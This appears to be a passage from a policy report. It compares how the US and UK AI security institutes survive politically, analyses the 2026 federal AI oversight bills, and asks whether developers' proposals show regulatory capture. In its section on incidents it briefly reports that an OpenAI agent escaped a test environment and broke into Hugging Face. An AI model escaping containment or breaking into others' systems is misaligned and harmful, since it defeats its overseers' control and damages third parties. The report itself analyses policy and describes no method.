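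Developers' support explains more, though the letters are probably the least important part of it. Since 2023 nobody in power seems to have made a serious attempt to close the institute, so its industry allies have never had to defend it as AHCPR's allies did when the House voted that agency no money. They tried to win a statute for the institute and failed, but they did give it access to their models. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all withdrew from their agreements, the institute would lose the chance to examine the most capable models before release or without their safeguards, and the administration would have less use for it. It could still test Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, because anyone can download those. The developers' cooperation therefore sustains the testing of their own models, and the public no longer sees the results of that testing.

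A developer that disliked the institute's findings, or their publication, could decline to provide its next model, whereas a drug company must deal with FDA whether it likes the agency or not. Developers have not visibly used this influence. But it gives the institute a reason to accommodate them even if no company ever makes a threat, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether the institute had done so.

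The institute's usefulness to national security officials best fits what it gained and lost. It kept or gained the work those officials wanted, on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and Chinese models. It lost the freedom to publish when officials began to worry that new models could help attackers, as one would expect if its most important users preferred secrecy. Developers' support alone would not predict the October guidance written with the NSA or the 2027 budget request's emphasis on security threats. The evidence is circumstantial, because the administration has never said why it kept the institute. The same officials who value testing might also have been content for another agency to do it.

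They already have alternatives. According to Transformer, the institute has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, and companies are used to dealing with it, which the NSA may find hard to match. But the NSA now has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, and the June order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding who sees the classified results.

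## Britain's AI Security Institute: users inside government

Like the American institute, Britain's AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and needs the developers' consent to do so. Yet it has several times the American institute's budget and much closer ties to the head of government. Largely the same companies cooperate with both institutes, so their support cannot explain the difference. A likelier reason is that the British institute has made itself useful to more parts of its government, though it has also never faced a government that disliked it.

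### Three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour minister responsible, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

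AI Now, a research group, thought that more than the institute's name had changed. It saw the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI, and it warned that frontier models themselves have security weaknesses. The new focus may still have helped the institute last, because officials worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons whichever party is in power.

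The institute has no statutory basis. In March 2025 a minister wrote that the government intended to legislate on the most powerful AI systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Asked in October about giving the institute binding powers, the government answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In December an MP called it "profoundly disappointing" that no AI bill would come in that session and asked for a stronger statutory remit (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025).

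Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on July 20, 2026, and the next day broke up the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reports that most of it merged with the business department. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026).

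*Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026) reports that technology companies had objected as soon as the plan leaked. According to Huxiu, the president of the Royal Society and several university leaders also opposed it, though two former science ministers and the association of leading universities supported the merger. Burnham closed the department despite its large clientele and £13.9 billion research budget.

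The institute survived the reorganization, and at the end of November its website still described it as part of the abolished department. Ball (2026) observed in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that few of the new prime minister's priorities seemed to involve technology, whereas Starmer had hoped that AI would help the economy grow. Three months later, Burnham's government nevertheless gave the institute more money.

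### How much larger the British budget is

The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that of the American institute, and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press report published by ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

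These comparisons differ mainly in what they count on the American side. At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million:

| American budget | What it includes | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The yearly allocation that the Associated Press gives | 8.8 |
| $11 million | The 2026 figure in NIST's budget documents | 8.0 |
| $15 million | Transformer's figure, which adds half of a two-year $10 million loan | 5.9 |

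The gap may soon change. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gives no period for the money, which would raise the annual budget by about 60 percent if spread over three years but by only 18 percent if spread over ten.

### Who uses the tests

The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organizations on cyberattacks, perhaps has the clearest use for the institute's work. If the institute's testers find that an unreleased model can break into a kind of network that earlier models could not, the centre can warn hospitals and power companies before criminals have the model. The warning goes out of date when another model appears a few months later, so the centre, unlike users of NIST's AI risk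 framework, soon needs the testers again.

Transformer reports that the institute works with the centre, contributes to regulators' work, and often finds weaknesses that other government agencies miss. The institute has also shared people with the rest of government. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, became its interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung helped run the institute's tests as its chief technology officer while also serving as the prime minister's adviser on AI.

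Personal ties like these can end quickly. Leung gave up both jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, 2026). The institute still had the prime minister's attention in November. Its directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, and his office published it the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

Members of Parliament seem to get less from the institute than ministers do. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay is minor, but the committee examines the department that absorbed most of the institute's former parent, and the institute might one day need the committee's help.

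Developers use the findings too. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the American one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens in pre-release tests. Neither article describes a particular flaw or what the developer did about it, so the lists are better evidence that developers value the tests than that the tests made the models much safer. The American institute may be missing from the lists partly because its agreements provide for sharing results confidentially.

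Independent testers and other countries' institutes use Inspect, the British institute's software for running evaluations. Because Inspect is open source, they could keep using it if the institute closed, so they have less reason to defend the institute than the cyber centre does.

### Officials compared with companies

Officials have some advantages over companies as defenders of a testing body. They can speak to the Treasury while it is still deciding the budget, so they don't need to organize a public campaign. They also have no reason to want lenient results. A developer may prefer to keep a serious flaw out of the public report, but a security official needs to know about the flaw and loses nothing when the developer looks bad. A minister told the House of Lords that the institute's research was "advice the Government listen to and take very seriously," according to Westminster Brief,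 which publishes parliamentary records. The new money suggests that ministers meant this, although they tend to say such things about their own agencies.

Users in government gave the American institute much less protection, because the National Security Agency was able to take over the classified tests. The British institute has no obvious rival of that kind, and Transformer calls it the government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI. Officials will probably defend an institute reliably only while they can't get the same work done elsewhere.

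The institute's users inside government also share a superior. Civil servants have to carry out a minister's decision even when it goes against them, whereas companies can keep lobbying. The Office of Technology Assessment had a similar weakness, since its clients could lose power in a single election. The British institute is somewhat safer because most civil servants keep their jobs when the government changes. A new minister who wanted to close it would still hear from the same people at the cyber centre, though only in private.

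So far, users inside government look like a more reliable source of support for the institute's existence and budget than outside companies, but they are much less help in getting access to the models.

### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. The office's head had already told the American institute to pause its public reports. An American official explained to Politico that the developers are "American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model (reported in Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

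Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the reported request as the institute's second blow that month. The institute could still test the publicly available models, but it could no longer warn about them before release.

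On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so the interruption was longer for Anthropic's models.

Neither developer publicly defended the institute. Anthropic appears to have complied, and both companies declined to comment. They do not seem to have protested publicly over the American institute's troubles either. British officials may have argued for access privately. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations two days before the request became public, and a prime minister, unlike the head of a testing body, can raise such a matter with a president. But the Straits Times gives no reason for the reversal, so outsiders cannot tell whether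 British pressure contributed to it.

An earlier episode had shown that the institute could know more than most about a model and Britain could still lose access to it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June a minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations to have Mythos and Fable before release. A peer replied that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw both models from everyone who was not a US citizen.

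Like its American counterpart, the institute also has a reason to accommodate developers in what it publishes, because they could withhold their next model. British ministers have a further reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and Anthropic. HM Treasury's October announcement included up to £200 million in model credits from the two companies for a new biosecurity laboratory, which is separate from the institute.

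### A law to compel testing

In October the government proposed a partial remedy, a new clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalize those that refuse. Smith objected that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine the clause. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the institute as relying on goodwill and said that changing this would take legislation.

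Such a power would work best on companies that want to sell in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. A developer that found the British tests burdensome could release its model there later. The law would also do little if the White House forbade a company to share a model, because the company would have to break either British or American rules. And a developer that has to cooperate may hand over only what the law requires, whereas the institute says it now gets privileged access to how companies develop their models.

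*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Companies have found the institute easy to accept because it lacks power. If it became part of a system of inspections and penalties, developers would have a reason to organize against it for the first time.

### No hostile government yet

Part of the difference in funding between the British and American institutes may come from the two countries' constitutions rather than from the institutes' users. A British prime minister with a secure majority in the House of Commons controls the budget, so money that the government promises usually arrives, whereas an American president has to persuade Congress to approve it.

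The same arrangement makes a British agency easier to close. Energy Star's defenders could turn to Congress, but the British institute's defenders could not appeal to Parliament against a determined prime minister in the same way, as opponents of the July reorganization found.

No prime minister has yet wanted to close the institute. The Conservatives created it and Labour kept it, and a Conservative peer, Lord Kirkhope, said in April 2025 that it "clearly needs resources," according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Britain's Climate Change Act looked equally safe while the main parties agreed on it. The American institute has passed a harder test in one respect, because it survived a president who revoked the order it was based on. The British institute has more money and influence, but that does not show it would survive a similar change.

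### A possible clientele outside government

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should depend less on early access to models. One of their proposals is that it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the companies that test and certify AI systems for others. This would give the institute defenders outside government. By their account, the organizations that have grown up around the institute and the Bletchley summit have created 12,500 jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The institute could develop Inspect into a standard tool for the industry and help set the requirements for firms that test AI in power grids and other critical systems. Britain's national accreditation body could then certify the firms that meet them.

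A firm that had trained its staff on Inspect and won contracts because of its certificate would lose money if the requirements fell out of date. Similar investments helped airline deregulation last. The firms would also want more tests to be compulsory and would favor the tests they already know how to sell. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. The firms could defend the institute's budget in public, which civil servants cannot, but they would be no better able to make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

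## The federal AI bills of 2026: who gains and who pays

Private firms that test AI systems might one day defend Britain's institute. In the United States, two of the four main oversight proposals of 2026 would create a market for such firms by requiring the largest developers to hire auditors. The other two would mainly give the US institute a basis in law. None had become law by early December. An agency can test models for willing companies, supervise audits of unwilling ones and pay for research, so Wilson's types fit each of these functions better than they fit the agency as a whole.

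### Four proposals

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the US institute into law under yet another name and authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount.

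The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep testing voluntary. The institute could not regulate anyone, and it could publish a company's information only with that company's consent. The director could publish assessments and send findings directly to the National Security Council. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director without a fixed term, so the law would not have protected Collin Burns, whom the White House removed after four days. The institute's legal basis would expire after five years.

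Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February. The bill would also authorize the institute and add prize competitions, public datasets and test facilities shared with national laboratories. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Todd Young, 2026) says the new version reflects President Trump's AI Action Plan and the 2025 renaming of the institute.

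In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would give the institute $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The institute's director would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and large developers would have to hire one. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the audits would occur twice a year. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models. Both the audit requirement and the override would end after three years unless Congress renewed them.

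Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the whole draft. In July they turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which sorts developers by size. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives these tiers:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Reports on new models and on serious safety incidents |
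| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Also a public safety framework and a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Also continuing assessment by a licensed auditor |

The yearly audit would check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The licensed auditor would judge whether the framework is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A startup that spent $3 billion on training but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, so it would not need an outside audit, however capable its model was.

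### Inside or outside NIST

The proposals also differ on who should do the work. The AI Security and Innovation Act would keep the institute in NIST, but let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move it elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency. The June draft would have had the institute license auditors. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

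Other bills would give AI oversight to other departments. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes one by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced models, and a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Trahan argued for the Commerce Department, where the work would be "out in the open where the public can see it."

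Creating a new under secretary would probably be better for the institute than the June draft, which would have the institute's director license developers' auditors. Developers might share less with the institute's testers if the director had that role. But an office outside NIST would have to find its own allies, and if the under secretary hired good testers, Congress might question whether it still needed the institute.

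### Five functions

| Function | Who gains | Who pays | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing and standards | Developers, security agencies, companies that buy AI | Taxpayers | Client politics, partly majoritarian |
| Mandatory audits | The public, and the auditors | The largest developers | Entrepreneurial, with some interest-group politics |
| Power to block a release | The public | The developer of the blocked model | Entrepreneurial |
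| Rules that weigh most on small or open-weight developers | Large developers | Small developers and their customers | Client politics |
| General safety research | Everyone, and researchers in particular | Taxpayers | Majoritarian, partly client politics |

**Voluntary testing** costs twenty million dollars a year, or about six cents per American, so nobody has a reason to organize against it. Developers and trade associations had been asking Congress for such a law since 2024, and the committee vote was unanimous, as client politics would predict.

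**Mandatory audits** would cost a few companies money and protect a public that may never notice the benefit. The typology predicts industry resistance, and there was some. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.

But the loudest opposition came from people who might be expected to favor audits. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no," and the policy group ARI, which had campaigned for the institute, also criticized it. They objected to the override of state laws, as did some conservatives, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called it a "non-starter." The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

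The override benefits the few companies that would otherwise have to follow several states' rules. Combining it with audits gave developers something in return for the cost of the audits, but it turned consumer groups and unions against the bill. An analysis of the audits alone would have missed most of this fight.

The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to cover only state rules on catastrophic risk, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, and more groups supported it. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes praise from AI safety groups and from Fathom, which promotes a competitive market of independent verifiers. Such verifiers would be a concentrated group of beneficiaries, which entrepreneurial politics usually lacks. They do not yet have licensed businesses to protect, so they are much weaker than the developers.

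ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects that the override would take effect at once and never expire, while a market of auditors would take years to build. A weakness of the June draft was that its audits would have lapsed after three years. But the override would have lapsed with them, so developers would have had a reason to support renewal, as drug companies do when FDA's fee law is about to expire.

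**The power to block a release** would impose the most concentrated burden. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day for each violation.

Developers might still prefer the FRONTIER Act to the present arrangement. The Act would let a developer demand a hearing and appeal to a court, whereas in 2026 the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's without any such procedure. The Act would also forbid any other federal official to restrict a model on the same grounds, though officials could presumably get around this by giving a different reason, such as export control. Because the bill would limit the government's power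 as well as add to it, the developers' position is harder to predict than the typology suggests.

Stigler's theory of regulation suggests that an industry with a few rich companies will get rules that weigh most on small developers. The bills of 2026 mostly weigh more on large ones. The Office of Lori Trahan (2026) defended the June draft's override by pointing out that a California law on training data applies to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. The draft would have replaced that law with duties for frontier developers only. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the under secretary raise its size thresholds but not lower them.

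One reason may be that small developers have rich investors, who can organize even though the startups themselves may be too scattered to do so. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, are among the largest political donors in the industry.

Some burdens would still be uneven. Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million. That is 1.5 percent of the roughly $333 million a year that a company at the bottom of the large tier spends on AI, but 0.15 percent for a company that spends ten times as much. A developer that publishes its model's weights would also have trouble complying if the government ordered a suspension, because it cannot take back copies that other people have already downloaded.

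**General research** has almost no opponents. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, permanent. It also approved bills on training people to build trustworthy AI and on tracking flaws in AI systems. Universities would benefit directly, so the politics are not purely majoritarian. Only some of this work concerns safety, and Congress could fund all of it without funding any tests of dangerous models.

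### Why the cheap bill did not pass

By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees since the start of the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The typology explains why no one opposed the voluntary bill, but a bill also needs someone to make it a priority, and the institute's supporters lost little by waiting, as in 2024.

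House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police." John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no AI bill ready for a vote and cited the short calendar and other priorities. A bill can skip the Senate calendar if nobody objects, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked two attempts to do this with AI safety bills. The Senate blocked an "emergency button" bill even though its sponsor, John Kennedy of Louisiana, is a Republican, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

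The voluntary bill may also have been more useful as part of a larger one. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft included provisions to authorize the institute, and a popular provision can help pass an unpopular one, such as the override of state laws. Senate negotiators were working on a similar trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined the power to block models with an override of state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that those talks had stalled by the end of September. Such bargaining probably did not help the smaller bill, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2024 effort failed before any of these packages existed.

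### Election money

Political committees linked to the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is nearly eight times what Congress appropriates for the institute each year.

Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

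In entrepreneurial politics, we would expect the companies that bear the cost of regulation to spend money and its advocates to rely on public anger. In 2026 both sides had industry money, which looks more like interest-group politics.

The two networks backed opposite sides in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge's slightly lower total for spending for and against Bores, $21.3 million, is 42 percent of the networks' spending on primaries.

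After that, Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and attributes this to the public's growing dislike of AI. Another possible reason is that a donor who wants access to legislators benefits from backing likely winners. The largest amount spent on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's committees spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

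That nickname hints at a limit of this evidence. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day, but people who are angry about a data center near their homes may have no opinion on whether an auditor should inspect a model. Still, a politician who wants to rouse the public against AI companies now has an audience. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

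### When an incident changes the costs

One objection to this exercise is that an accident changes how people see the costs and benefits. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The beneficiaries of mandatory audits had been people who might be harmed someday, but after the break-in they also included companies that could imagine being the next target. If enough of these companies organized, audits would move from entrepreneurial to interest-group politics. If voters more broadly became worried, their politics might become majoritarian.

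Members of Congress responded with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, described in Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the same week, and Erin Houchin, one of its Republican cosponsors, cited the escape in Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors had been revising the FRONTIER Act for seven weeks, so the incident probably affected its reception more than its contents.

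The developers' incentives also changed after more incidents came to light in September. Amodei called for slower development, Altman agreed, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. A company that has already slowed down loses less from a law that requires its competitors to slow down too.

Yet Congress passed none of the bills. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord that promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord may have weakened the case for a law because worried legislators could cite it as action already taken. Interest in Congress continued after news coverage faded. In November, 26 House members formed a caucus on AI safety. Seven of them were Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*), despite the White House's opposition to regulation.

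The objection is right that a program's category can change, and Wilson's account partly allows for this, since an advocate who wants to rouse the public usually needs a scandal. The greater danger is that someone who classifies a program after the event can always find a type that fits. Mandatory audits, when classified in June, were entrepreneurial and unlikely to pass without public alarm. The public did become alarmed, but not enough to overcome leaders who preferred voluntary measures.

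### The Congress of 2027

All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Trump can still veto bills, and most will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

The AI Security and Innovation Act has the best prospects, because it has support from both parties and could be attached to a larger must-pass bill. The main open question is funding. The Future of AI Innovation Act should gain from Cantwell being the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. But Cantwell has since become more ambitious, and in October she announced a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She may prefer to use the new majority to advance that framework.

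The Great American AI Act is unlikely to return as a single bill. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance, since Trahan will be in the majority and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has cited her work as an example of the party's efforts on AI. The bill's supporters will have to decide how much of its override of state laws to keep. Cantwell has opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, while many Republicans and much of the industry want the override more than anything else in the bill. A version with strong audits and no override might please most Democrats, but developers would have little reason to support it and Trump would have little reason to sign it.

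## Do developers' policy proposals show capture?

The prospects of these bills in 2027 depend partly on the frontier developers. In June and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan for outside tests of advanced models before release. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. A company may ask for supervision because it is worried about its own products, expects to influence the supervisor, or prefers one federal law to many state ones. Differences between the plans help to distinguish these motives.

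### What the developers asked for

OpenAI published its plan on June 2, and Khan (2026) reviews it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wanted Congress to make the US institute permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and have its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Under the plan, once the institute had enough experts and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release.

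The institute could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If the institute missed a deadline set by law, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also accepted yearly outside audits and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and it wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

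Suppose the deadline is 30 days and the institute has two teams, each of which needs 30 days to test a model. If five developers submit models on the same day, three of the models can go on sale before the institute has tested them. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when the institute was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. At the FDA, a late review has the opposite effect, because the drug stays off the market until the agency decides.

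Altman was lobbying in Washington at about the same time. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that he asked for more testing money and more scientists at the Commerce Department, and urged Congress to reject any requirement that developers get federal approval before a release. In 2023, however, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

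Anthropic asked for much more. On June 10, Amodei published an essay and a framework that would give the government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments," according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that qualified third parties would have to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or pull it from the market. Amodei compared this to the inspections that aircraft must pass. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the idea went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

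Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded standards body whose reviews would be voluntary at first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that the three companies disagreed mainly about whether the government alone should have the final say.

OpenAI's position on state laws shifted over the summer. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois but warned states against "mission creep," arguing that highly technical reviews belonged with federal experts. On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements for the few laboratories with the most capable systems before it adjourned. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which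 it had not backed before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in its models' capabilities. For the details of a federal law, Lehane referred readers to the June plan, under which the institute could not block a release.

### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for a claim of capture. First, the claimant must say what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong. Second, the claimant must show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Third, the claimant must show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it, so evidence of a motive alone is not enough.

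Few accusations of capture would meet so strict a standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest among American agencies, but even there they find it hard to prove the airlines' intent and action. They accept that the standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are far more common. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) used data on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents to argue that organizations are more likely to call the process captured when they fail to get the rule they wanted.

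Capture can also be weak or strong. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the public benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it completely. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

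Older writers on capture worried about industries that obtain rules to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture," in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. One of their examples is the federal override of state law in the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

Overriding state rules can turn a disappointing federal law into a harmful one. Suppose a federal testing law would bring the public $100 million a year in benefits and cost $20 million, for a net gain of $80 million. If developers obtain a lenient deadline that halves the benefits, the public still gains $30 million, so the capture is weak. If the law also cancels state rules worth $40 million a year, the public ends up $10 million worse off than if Congress had done nothing, and the capture is strong.

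### Choosing a benchmark

Carpenter prefers to measure the public interest by the intent of a statute, which isn't possible for the US institute because it has no statute. Experts don't agree on a substitute. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, far more than any other goal.

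Preventing severe harm is therefore a reasonable benchmark, and OpenAI and Anthropic both accept it, but it leaves out many other harms. Khan observes that OpenAI's plan defines safety by its worst cases, such as biological attacks and loss of control, and omits privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. That choice is defensible, and it also suits a company that sells products to the public, because most AI regulation responds to those everyday harms. Someone who cared mainly about discrimination could see the same plan as a shift toward the industry from the start.

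### Has policy moved toward the industry?

OpenAI's plan would serve the public better than today's voluntary tests, because the tests would be mandatory and the findings published. But it looks weak next to Anthropic's plan, because a developer that disagreed with an alarming result could go ahead anyway, and disclosure and later lawsuits would not undo a catastrophe.

How the plan compares with state laws depends on timing. California's law is already in force, but there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. If Congress overrode the state laws first and the institute then needed years to work out its methods, there would be a period with neither state laws nor working methods. Khan considers this the plan's most serious practical risk.

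Congress has adopted none of these plans, though, and capture requires a change in policy. A company that asks for a weak law and doesn't get it has only tried to influence policy. When Wei and colleagues interviewed experts more than two years before these plans appeared, most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

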